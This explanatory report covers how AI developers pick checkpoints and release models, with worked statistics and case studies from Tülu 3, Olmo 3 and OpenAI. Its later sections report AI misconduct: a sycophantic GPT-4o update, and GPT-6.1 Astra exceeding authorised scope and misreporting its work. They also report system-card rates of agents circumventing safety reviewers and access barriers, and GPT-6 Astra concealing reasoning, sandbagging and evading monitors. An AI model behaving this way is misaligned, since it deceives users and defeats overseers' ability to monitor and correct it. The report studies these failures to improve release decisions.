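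Choosing a separate checkpoint for each benchmark gave the highest scores, on average 1.7 to 2.0 points above the fixed-step rule. But those scores can come from different checkpoints, so a developer could not ship a single model that has all of them.

### What error does to each rule

Suppose the scores in the invented example are the true ones, and the developer measures each of them on 400 items with independent errors.

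On an equal-weight scorecard, B's total is half a point higher than A's. The standard error of that gap is about 1.5 points, so A would come out ahead about 37% of the time. Separating the two totals as reliably as 86 from 85 would take about 21,000 items for each score. A's total has a standard error of one point, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for its separate scores, because averaging reduces the error.

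Each gate applies to a single score, so averaging doesn't reduce the measurement error. With minimums of 82 and 85, C's true scores are a point above both, but it would miss at least one about half the time. B, whose true scores are below both minimums, would pass both about 5% of the time and would then usually win on capability.

Measurement error also makes an ordered rule stricter than intended if the rule measures its tolerance from the best score. If ten nearly equal checkpoints have true scores around 85, the highest measured score is nearly 88. A five-point tolerance then puts the cutoff just below 83, little more than two points below their true level.

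Measurement error adds checkpoints to the Pareto frontier that don't belong there. B is truly one point better than D on every score, but if D measures higher on even one score by luck, B no longer dominates it. That would happen about 84% of the time, and it becomes more likely as the developer measures more scores.

Requiring a checkpoint to dominate the production model is unreliable for the same reason. A's true win rate is exactly 50, so its measured win rate would fall below 50 about half the time. The rule would then reject the only checkpoint that should pass.

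### Comparing on the same prompts

When a rule depends on the difference between two models, the developer should test both on the same prompts and compare them prompt by prompt. The variance of the difference is

variance(X − Y) = variance(X) + variance(Y) − 2 × covariance(X, Y)

If the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, the covariance is positive and the difference becomes more precise.

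For example, suppose C and the production model give equally good responses to 380 of 400 refusal prompts. On the other 20, the production model alone is right 14 times and C alone is right six times. C is therefore two points worse. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of prompts that only one model gets right, then

standard error of the difference = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

which is 1.1 points here. With separate sets of 400 prompts it would be 2.4 points, and the developer would need more than four times as many prompts to match the paired result. Pairing does nothing for a fixed gate, which doesn't involve a second model.

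The developer should also avoid counting related items as independent evidence. Ten rewordings of one request provide less evidence than ten different requests, because a model that fails one rewording will probably fail the others. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which trains a small model on tasks the model proposes itself, counts each family of related items once. Its release rule requires stronger evidence that the model has improved than that it hasn't got worse. The improvement must be statistically significant in a paired test, but the rule accepts any measured drop of up to five points in accuracy on earlier test sets, with no allowance for measurement error.

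### Showing that a loss is small

A relative gate can allow for measurement error in two opposite ways. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) distinguishes both from a gate that uses the raw score. The table applies the three rules to C's two-point loss in refusal correctness, with a three-point margin and the paired standard error of 1.1.

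| Rule | C passes if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | measured change ≥ −3 | −2.0, passes |
| No detected harm | change + 1.645 standard errors ≥ −3 | −0.2, passes |
| Non-inferiority | change − 1.645 standard errors ≥ −3 | −3.8, fails |

Under the "no detected harm" rule, a checkpoint passes unless the test shows that its loss exceeds the margin. C would pass even with a measured loss of 4.8 points. A harmful checkpoint is also more likely to pass a smaller test, because the larger standard error makes harm harder to detect. Under a non-inferiority test, a new checkpoint passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. C would need about 1,350 prompts to pass if its measured loss stayed at two points.

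Zhang and colleagues simulated a checkpoint that was slightly too bad to release. It had lost 2.2 points on one of 32 slices of the test data, more than the two-point margin allowed, and had improved on the other 31. With 512 examples per slice, the raw-score gate released it 41% of the time, the "no detected harm" gate 99.7% and the non-inferiority test 2.6%. The "no detected harm" gate did worst partly because it required stronger evidence of harm on each slice to avoid false alarms across all 32.

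The developer can treat a fixed gate the same way by requiring the lower confidence bound, instead of the raw score, to reach the minimum. With 400 prompts and a gate at 85, a checkpoint would need to score at least 87.75. A checkpoint with a true score of 84 would then pass about 2% of the time, but one with a true score of 86 would still pass only about 16% of the time. A checkpoint would need a true score of about 89 to pass 80% of the time.

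Using the lower bound changes the choice in the example. A's measured refusal correctness of 90 has a lower bound of 87.5 and passes. C's score of 86 has a lower bound of 83.1 and fails, so A ships instead of C. Because the test is small, this in effect raises the standard by almost three points. If that seems too strict, a larger test would reduce the increase.

A strict test can reject every new model when data is limited. When Zhang and colleagues applied their procedure to a small public dataset of digits, they had too little data to certify a replacement, so it kept the existing model in every run, even when the new model's average accuracy had improved.

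### Several gates at once

Companies that run A/B tests, in which random groups of users receive different versions of a product, have long faced decisions with several scores. One option is an overall evaluation criterion, which can be a weighted scorecard of several measures. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe a rule that Spotify uses instead. The company ships a change only if

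1. at least one success metric improves significantly,
2. every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test,
3. no metric gets significantly worse, and
4. no check on the experiment itself fails.

In their example, a team hopes to increase the time people spend listening to music and uses podcast listening as a guardrail, so that the increase doesn't come from people listening to fewer podcasts. For a checkpoint, capability could be the success metric, with instruction adherence and the two refusal errors as guardrails.

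Success metrics and guardrails need different corrections. When any one of several success metrics can trigger a release, each added metric makes a release by chance more likely. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the allowed error rate, say 5%, by the number of success metrics. Guardrails don't need this correction, because a harmful change is released only if it passes all of them, including the one for the metric it harms. Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for slices.

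Guardrails make it harder for a good change to pass. Suppose a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails. Its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%, so a developer who adds these guardrails without enlarging the tests will reject most good checkpoints. To give a good change an 80% chance of passing all ten guardrails and one success metric, the developer would have to design each of the 11 tests for a pass rate of about 98%, which takes a little over twice as many prompts per test.

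### Fresh prompts for the finalist

A confidence bound limits the risk that a bad checkpoint passes by luck when the developer tests one checkpoint chosen beforehand, but not when the developer tests many and ships whichever passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated searches through 100 checkpoints, all slightly too bad to release. When they tested each checkpoint at the usual 5% level, at least one passed in 97.5% of searches. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

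That correction makes each test much stricter. The simplest alternative is to reserve some prompts, choose a finalist using the others, and test only that checkpoint on the reserved prompts. The finalist's new score is free of the winner's curse, however many candidates the developer compared. A third option is to fix the order of the candidates before the final test, test them in that order, and stop at the first failure.

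Reserving prompts leaves fewer for choosing the finalist, but this may make the choice only slightly worse. In the mathematical fine-tuning runs, using nearly ten times as many selection questions raised the chosen checkpoint's score by only a third of a point.

The reserved prompts are a valid test only once, because if the developer retrains a failed finalist and tests it on the same prompts until it passes, those prompts have become part of the search. When a finalist fails, Zhang and colleagues end the attempt and keep the existing model. A new attempt needs either new data or a repeated-testing plan made in advance.

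Before testing, the developer should therefore write a plan that fixes the weights and minimums, how many prompts each test will use, how many checkpoints can reach the final test, and what happens if none passes. Otherwise someone can keep adding prompts to a failing test and stop when the score happens to rise above the minimum.

### How GitHub Copilot's editing model was chosen

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes in unusual detail how Microsoft's researchers chose a checkpoint for a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. They tested a checkpoint from every 100 training steps on 19 cases based on earlier failures, then tested more checkpoints around the promising ones, sometimes at ten-step intervals. They tested the best on four larger benchmarks, then in internal use, and finally in A/B tests with users.

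In the two runs that produced the shipped models, every checkpoint passed at least 14 of the 19 cases, but scores varied between neighbouring checkpoints. Each shipped checkpoint had the highest score in its run. With only 19 cases, luck can affect scores considerably. If ten checkpoints each had a 90% chance of passing any one case, and all results were independent, at least one of the ten would pass all 19 about 77% of the time. Testing more checkpoints near a high-scoring one increases the chance of a lucky result.

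There are two reasons to think luck was not the whole explanation. Each run had a stretch of consecutive checkpoints that passed at least 18 of the 19 cases, and the researchers used the cases only to screen for known faults. They caution that the scores are not independent evidence of overall quality. Among nine later candidates that reached A/B tests, the scores had almost no relationship with how much of the suggested code users kept.

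The final model passed 18 of the 19 cases. Its predecessor had passed them all, and a rule requiring all 19 would have rejected the new model. The new model sometimes duplicated code, as did every other checkpoint of the new version that the researchers evaluated. They reviewed the fault, judged its impact limited and accepted it in return for better code completion, including a rise from 75.9% to 82.3% on multi-line tasks.

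In the A/B tests, the researchers required the intended improvement and no statistically significant decline in the guardrails, which alone is a "no detected harm" rule. They recognised this weakness and also delayed releases when the results were too uncertain to rule out a decline. In the final experiment, however, the amount of suggested code that users still had after five minutes fell by 2.4%, give or take 6.0 points. The data were therefore compatible with a loss of more than 8%, and a non-inferiority test with a 5% margin would have failed.

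The researchers also A/B tested 24 candidates and reported 12 metrics for each, but did not adjust their significance tests for either number. Their main result for the final version, a 10% fall in dismissed suggestions, had a p-value of 0.045. After a correction for the 12 metrics alone, that result is no longer significant, but the improvements in speed still are. The published estimates come from the same experiments that the researchers used to choose the models, which the researchers acknowledge can inflate the estimates. Another A/B test of the chosen model alone, with new users, would have given a fairer estimate.

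## Published selection procedures: Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025) are general assistants, whereas GitHub Copilot's editing model does one job. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, has published similar detail about its two models. It released the scores and weights from each training stage and explained how its researchers chose between candidates. Outsiders can therefore work out what Ai2 gave up by using each selection rule.

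### Tülu 3's rule

Tülu 3 is now mainly of historical interest. Its 8-billion-parameter version solved 44% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark. A year later, an Olmo 3 assistant of similar size solved 87% in a slightly different test set-up.

Tülu 3's last training stage was reinforcement learning on about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Half were mathematics problems and half were instructions with checkable constraints. None of the prompts tested refusals. Lambert and colleagues evaluated the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 training steps and picked the checkpoint with the "best overall performance on MATH and IFEval".

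That is a compensatory rule with two scores, although the researchers don't say how they combined them. Refusal correctness has no weight. MATH and IFEval measure skills this stage trained directly, so the rule would not detect damage to anything else.

The researchers probably considered more than those two scores. Some runs reached 84.8 on IFEval, compared with 82.4 for the chosen checkpoint, but Lambert and colleagues note that such models tended to do worse on other tests, which lowered their average. Elsewhere they say they chose the checkpoint that did best on their development tests, which produce 12 scores, including safety. Following the two descriptions could lead to different checkpoints.

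The table shows all 12 scores after each stage. The last column shows each score's change in the final stage divided by 12, which is the effect of that change on the average.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Final | Effect of final stage on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | −0.04 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | −0.02 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | −0.09 |
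| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.0 | +0.03 |
| DROP (reading) | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | +0.01 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | +0.14 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | +0.28 |
| HumanEval (code) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 0 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | +0.05 |
| IFEval (instruction adherence) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | +0.11 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | +0.08 |
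| Safety (refusal correctness) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | −0.14 |
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | +0.4 |

Another table in the same report lists the last two averages as 64.4 and 64.8 because its BigBenchHard scores are lower, but the gain is the same.

In the final stage, safety fell by 1.7 points, which lowered the average by 0.14. GSM8K rose by 3.3 points, which raised the average by 0.28. MATH rose by 1.7 points, enough to offset the safety loss by itself. The 11 scores other than safety rose by a combined 6.5 points, so the average would have risen even if safety had fallen by 6 points.

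The gain of 0.4 is only slightly larger than the spread between repeated runs of the supervised stage. When Lambert and colleagues ran that stage with five random seeds, the averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. The 1.3-point rise on IFEval amounts to about seven of its roughly 540 prompts. Because the researchers used IFEval to pick the checkpoint, the winner's curse probably inflated that rise.

Lambert and colleagues kept a second set of benchmarks that they never looked at during development. That set includes a new test of instruction following but no safety test, so it provides no held-out check on refusals.

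### Inside the safety score

Tülu 3's safety score is the average of six tests. All six check whether the model refuses harmful requests, and XSTest and WildJailbreak also check whether it answers harmless ones.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
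| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |

The largest loss is on Do-Anything-Now, which places harmful requests inside jailbreaks, texts written to make a model ignore its safety training. The model failed to refuse 35 of the 300 prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 114 at the end of training, an increase too large to be chance. The drop in refusal rate from 69.7% to 62.0% in the final stage is less certain, at about two standard errors if the two results are independent. On HarmBench, which uses harmful requests without the jailbreak text, the model still refused 94.7%.

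The model's XSTest score improved over the same stages. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similar wording. The model refused fewer harmful requests on the other tests, so its XSTest score probably rose because it refused fewer safe prompts. The published score combines errors on safe and unsafe prompts, so it doesn't show whether this is the case.

Do-Anything-Now is one of six tests that make up one of the 12 scores, so its weight in the overall average is 1/72. The model's result on it fell 26.3 points over the two later stages, which lowered the average by only 0.37 points. Its AlpacaEval score rose 22.1 points, which added 1.84. A developer who looked only at the average would hardly notice that the model had become more than three times as likely to give in to these jailbreaks.

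### Three rules applied to the three stages

The choices below come from a reanalysis of the published figures. Lambert and colleagues used each of the three stages as the starting point for the next, so they never chose between them.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest average of the 12 scores | Final |
| Safety of at least 90, then highest average | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Pareto frontier on the 12 scores | All three |

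The minimum of 90 is only an example, and the result depends on it. With a minimum of 85, all three stages would pass and the final model would win on average score. With a minimum of 87, the final model would fail and the preference-tuned model would win.

Requiring a safety score of at least 90 also lowers other scores. The supervised checkpoint scores 7.6 points higher than the final model on safety, but 12.2 points lower on MATH and 9.6 points lower on IFEval. A developer who wanted to protect controllability would therefore gain on refusals but lose more on instruction adherence. If the developer also required at least 80 on IFEval, no checkpoint would qualify.

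All three checkpoints are on the Pareto frontier because each has the highest score on at least one measure. The supervised checkpoint scores highest on safety, BigBenchHard and both code tests, the preference-tuned checkpoint on MMLU and TruthfulQA, and the final checkpoint on mathematics, reading, IFEval and AlpacaEval.

A developer could also raise the weight on safety and split the rest equally between the other 11 scores. The final model scores highest until safety has about 26% of the weight, roughly three times its share in the published average. The preference-tuned model then leads up to about 46%, and the supervised model leads above that. Doubling safety's published weight would therefore not change the choice, but a developer who gave safety a third of the weight would have stopped one stage earlier, at the preference-tuned model.

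### Olmo 3's procedure

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a longer procedure. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. For Instruct, the researchers chose the final checkpoint as follows:

1. After preference tuning, they kept two candidates. One had the best average score, and the other had slightly lower scores but made a better impression when people tried it. They ran reinforcement learning on both.
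2. They ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score.
3. If checkpoints tied, they put more emphasis on tests that do not reward long answers.
4. They tried the model by hand to look for regressions and unwanted behaviour that the benchmarks might miss.

The first step leaves two candidates, one better on the benchmarks and the other better in use. Neither dominates the other, as on a Pareto frontier, and the researchers postponed the choice until they had more evidence.

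In preference data, the preferred response is often the longer one, so models learn to be wordy. To counter this, Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat examples so that the preferred and rejected responses differed by at most 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The resulting model scored lower on mathematics, but hands-on testers almost always preferred it, and the researchers decided to put usability first. After reinforcement learning, this model also did better on the benchmarks, so choosing on average score alone after preference tuning would have discarded the better starting point.

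The second step is a weighted scorecard, and the third is an ordered rule. The third step needs a tolerance for deciding when scores are tied, but the published description does not define one.

Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 tests three times on each of 14 models to see how much the scores varied. The standard deviation was 0.88 points on IFEval, one of the three noisiest tests, and 0.25 on MATH. If the errors on different tests are independent, the gap between two models' averages over the 14 tests has a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so it would be reasonable to treat gaps of less than half a point as ties. The choice of prompts adds error that repeated runs on the same prompts do not measure.

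The hands-on check, which the researchers call a "vibe test", can rule out a checkpoint even though it has no written minimum score. It influenced at least one training decision. The researchers tried limiting answers to 8,000 and 16,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and the benchmark scores hardly changed. In an internal demo, however, they noticed undesirable behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model with the longer limit and in the 32-billion-parameter model with the shorter one, so they used 8,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 16,000 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

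Such a check can catch faults that nobody thought to measure. It also gives the testers a lot of discretion, so another team could try the same checkpoint and reach a different verdict. A developer could reduce this problem by fixing the questions in advance and not telling the testers which checkpoint produced each answer.

### Where adherence and refusals enter

Olmo 3's selection procedure measures instruction adherence with IFEval, one of the development tests. The researchers treated the harder IFBench as an unseen test, which gives some protection against choosing a checkpoint that is good only at IFEval's constraints. The role of refusals is less clear, because the researchers report a safety score but do not specify, in describing the ranking, whether the average includes it.

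For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, including safety in the average would have made little difference. The plain average of the 20 published scores, which include safety, rose from 50.0 after preference tuning to 53.3 after reinforcement learning, and four mathematics tests account for more than two thirds of the rise. Safety fell from 89.9 to 87.6, but with equal weights it could have fallen to about 23 before the average stopped rising. Ettinger and colleagues may have used a different average, but any plain average over so many capability tests would give safety very little influence.

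The tie-break could help instruction adherence, because a longer answer does not make it easier to meet a word limit. But the researchers give only mathematics tests as examples of those that reward length, and do not list the tests they emphasized instead. The hands-on check could cover refusals if the testers tried harmful requests, but they would be unlikely to notice a two-point fall from a few dozen questions. They could notice a collapse like Tülu 3's on Do-Anything-Now if they used jailbreaks.

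The researchers trained the Think model with several learning rates (which set how far each training step changes the weights), picked candidates by benchmark scores and then tried each one by hand. The final supervised checkpoint is a weighted average of two candidates' weights. Such a merge isn't always better than a single run. For Tülu 3, the best merge's average score was 0.1 points higher than the best single run's at 8 billion parameters and 0.1 points lower at 70 billion.

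### More training in Olmo 3.1

The same report covers Olmo 3.1, which Ai2 released later. The four-step procedure also applies to that release's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model. For the Think model, the researchers extended the reinforcement learning run from 750 to 2,300 steps. They stopped because computing power was limited, although performance was still improving.

The longer run raised IFEval from 89.0 to 93.8, IFBench from 47.6 to 68.1 and safety from 68.8 to 83.6. The main loss was in preference, where the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 74.2 to 69.1. A rule that required the new version to score at least as well as the old one on every measure would have rejected it, despite the almost 15-point gain in safety.

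Safety scores did not always fall in the later stages. The table gives the score after each stage for seven models. Comparisons between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 may not be fair, because their safety evaluations may have differed.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
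| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

Preference tuning lowered safety in four of the seven models, and reinforcement learning lowered it in three. IFEval scores rose during reinforcement learning in all seven, as expected, since that stage rewarded the models for meeting similar constraints. A developer therefore can't assume that a gain in capability or adherence must lower safety by a certain amount.

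### Correcting the data

If particular training examples cause a loss, the developer may be able to remove the loss instead of deciding how much of it to accept. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, tried to do this with Olmo. Preference tuning had improved the model's general capabilities but made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as one for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

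Goodfire traced part of this regression to individual examples in Dolci, Olmo 3's preference data. In these examples, the preferred response encouraged compliance with a harmful request and the rejected response discouraged it, so training on them taught the model to comply.

Such pairs may have arisen from how Ettinger and colleagues built much of the data. They took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, assuming the larger model's answer would usually be better. If the larger model complied with a harmful request and the smaller one refused, training on the pair would reward compliance.

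Goodfire then tested changes to the data that aimed to reduce the regression while keeping the other gains. Ai2's account shows that a developer can look for the cause of a trade-off, but it gives no figures for how much of the regression Goodfire removed. Goodfire's method also predicts changes in behaviour before a full training run, including some that nobody had planned to test, such as a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters kill fish by passing gas in a pond.

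An experiment with Tülu 3's supervised data gives firmer evidence that improving safety need not lower other scores. When Lambert and colleagues removed the safety examples, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the other scores changed little (MATH rose by 1.1 points and IFEval fell by 1.8). Removing a large set of real user conversations did involve a trade-off, since safety rose by 2.1 points but AlpacaEval fell from 12.4 to 7.5.

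Retraining a small model can be cheap. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 75 hours on eight GPUs, or 600 GPU-hours. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume for an H100 GPU, repeating both stages would cost about $1,200, plus the cost of finding the faulty examples and testing the new model. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about nine days on a far larger cluster, so a developer of a large model has more reason to ask whether the loss is small enough to accept instead of retraining.

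## How commercial developers describe their decisions

Ai2 published enough scores for outsiders to try other rules on its checkpoints. OpenAI has explained its release decisions mostly in words, describing what evidence it gathers, which tests can stop a launch, and why it shipped or withheld particular models. Its account of a mistake in April 2025 is especially useful because the model's scores conflicted with the judgments of people who tried it.

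### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of evidence that the company used when reviewing an update.

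| Evidence | What it covered | April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, code, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harmful requests from malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
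| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI says that only the safety evaluations could block a launch. It also tested for deception and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. OpenAI therefore required a model to pass tests for certain harms, then made an overall judgement without publishing how it weighted the different results.

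OpenAI's decision about whether to withhold the update was difficult because it had only the expert testers' impressions, not a score, to weigh against the good results. The testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

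The decision resembles the "no detected harm" rule. No deployment test tracked sycophancy, so no score could have shown it getting worse. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made their work part of the release process. Because a gate protects only against what it measures, a model could refuse every malicious request and still praise an honest user's reckless plan.

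### How approval entered both training and testing

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which rate answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

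Adding a benchmark to a weighted scorecard reduces the weight of the existing scores. If the primary score has 60% of the weight and the developer gives a new benchmark 20%, scaling the others down in proportion, the primary score's weight falls to 48%.

The A/B test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as did the new reward signal, so it was not an independent check on that signal, even though it involved real users. Training that rewards approval will probably raise approval in a later test, whether the answers have become more useful or just more agreeable. A better check would have been to ask people some days later whether the advice had been good, or to have experts judge answers to users who were plainly wrong.

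OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. But if three changes each raise the rate of sycophantic answers by two points, all three pass a gate that allows a three-point rise, and the combined model is six points worse, or possibly more if the changes reinforce each other. Small permitted losses can therefore add up within one release, as they can over several, unless the developer applies the gate to the finished checkpoint.

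### Blocking a launch without a score

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Being able to restore an old model quickly makes it less risky to release a new one that developers have doubts about, but it does not undo what users have already done. Someone who left a job because the new model encouraged it would not get the job back when the old model was restored. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when the possible harm happens outside the software.

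After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch. It planned an earlier test phase with volunteers for some releases.

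An invented example shows why an impression can be enough to justify a delay. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of behaviour. Testers feel uneasy about 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Then

chance of a fault, given unease = (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 28%

Most updates that worry testers are still sound, but the developer does better to withhold them if the harm from a faulty update is more than about 2.6 times the benefit of a sound one. When testers aren't worried, the chance of a fault is only 4%.

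A developer can put off the decision to ship or reject an update for a few days, ask the testers for examples and write a test based on them. GitHub Copilot's researchers similarly delayed releases when the A/B results were too uncertain. If OpenAI had asked its testers for the five answers that bothered them most, someone might have recognised the pattern.

OpenAI's promise does not specify how many testers must object or how serious their concern must be. It lets people block a launch, whereas a minimum score would require them to block any model that fell below it. This matters most shortly before a launch date, when the people deciding will be under pressure to approve the model.

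### GPT-6.1 Astra: a bar or a trade-off?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The model was due in October 2026 as an update to GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model, but OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release it, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Most of the details come from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the *Wall Street Journal*.

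The new model gave up less often on hard tasks, an improvement in what OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it was worse at staying within the limits of what the user had authorised. According to Digital Trends, it could carry on without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at reporting what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal* did not name.

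*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Jain also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work. These descriptions suggest different decision rules, because a large enough gain can make up for a loss in a trade-off but not for failing to meet a bar.

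Either kind of rule could have rejected the model. In the invented figures below, the scorecard weights scope adherence at 70% and completion of hard tasks at 30%.

| | Tasks kept within scope (%) | Hard tasks completed (%) | Weighted total | Gate of 88 on scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production model | 90 | 70 | 84.0 | Passes |
| Candidate | 86 | 78 | 83.6 | Fails |
| More persistent candidate | 86 | 86 | 86.0 | Fails |

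The first candidate loses under either rule. The second has the same scope adherence but completes more tasks, so it wins on the scorecard but still fails the gate. To identify OpenAI's rule, an outsider would need to know whether the company would have released a more capable GPT-6.1 Astra with the same faults, and Jain's published remarks don't settle that. NDTV Profit writes that the gains "were not enough", which sounds as if OpenAI weighed them against the faults, but the wording is the outlet's, not Jain's.

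Jain may also have been describing two stages of the work. According to Digital Trends, Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. The company faces that trade-off during training and again when it decides where to set a minimum. Once the minimum is set, the release decision can still be a simple pass or fail. The phrase "didn't quite" fits this reading slightly better, because a pass-or-fail rule rejects even a near miss, but an interview is weak evidence for a specific formula.

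### Two ways to handle an obstacle wrongly

Scope adherence, much like refusal correctness, involves two possible errors. An agent can stop at an obstacle it may work around, for example by giving up when a web page fails to load instead of trying another source. It can also work around an obstacle it should respect, for example by looking for another way into someone's files after a system denies it access.

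A test that counts only completed tasks rewards an agent for getting past both obstacles. If GPT-6.1 Astra's improvement on laziness came from a test like this, some of the apparent gain in capability could have come from the scope problem. A test that counts only violations would instead give full marks to an agent that always stopped.

As with refusals, a developer could set a separate minimum for each kind of obstacle. OpenAI chose to investigate the cause of the regression while it continued to refine the underlying model. It may be able to improve scope adherence without giving up persistence if it can separate the two skills in training.

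### GPT-6 Astra: better behaved but harder to monitor

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release on 3 September 2026, had a different mix of results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several tests of whether agents respect limits, where lower figures are better.

| Share of test runs with each outcome (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
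| Tried to get round a safety reviewer that had rejected an action | 5 | 0 |
| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64 | 19 |
| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4 | 0 |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office tasks, without a confirmation policy | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| The same, with a confirmation policy | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The first three rows show results at the models' maximum reasoning effort. The confirmation policy in the last row is a set of instructions on when the agent must ask the user for approval. It more than halves Sol's rate but hardly changes Astra's, narrowing the gap from 15.4 points to 5. Users get the policy by default, so a scorecard based on the tests without it would make Astra's advantage over Sol look about three times as large as it is under the default policy.

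Astra did worse on monitorability, which is how easily a person or another model can detect misbehaviour, here by reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could control its chain of thought better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

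Neither model dominates the other on these scores, so a rule that required dominance would have rejected Astra. OpenAI released it, explaining that the worrying results came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The company also added monitoring to every external use of Astra with tools, which required considerable computing power.

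That argument is reasonable if the scope scores are reliable, but low monitorability makes some of them less reliable. OpenAI simulated using Astra on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and counted about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour than for Sol. It identified misbehaviour by examining the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, part of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

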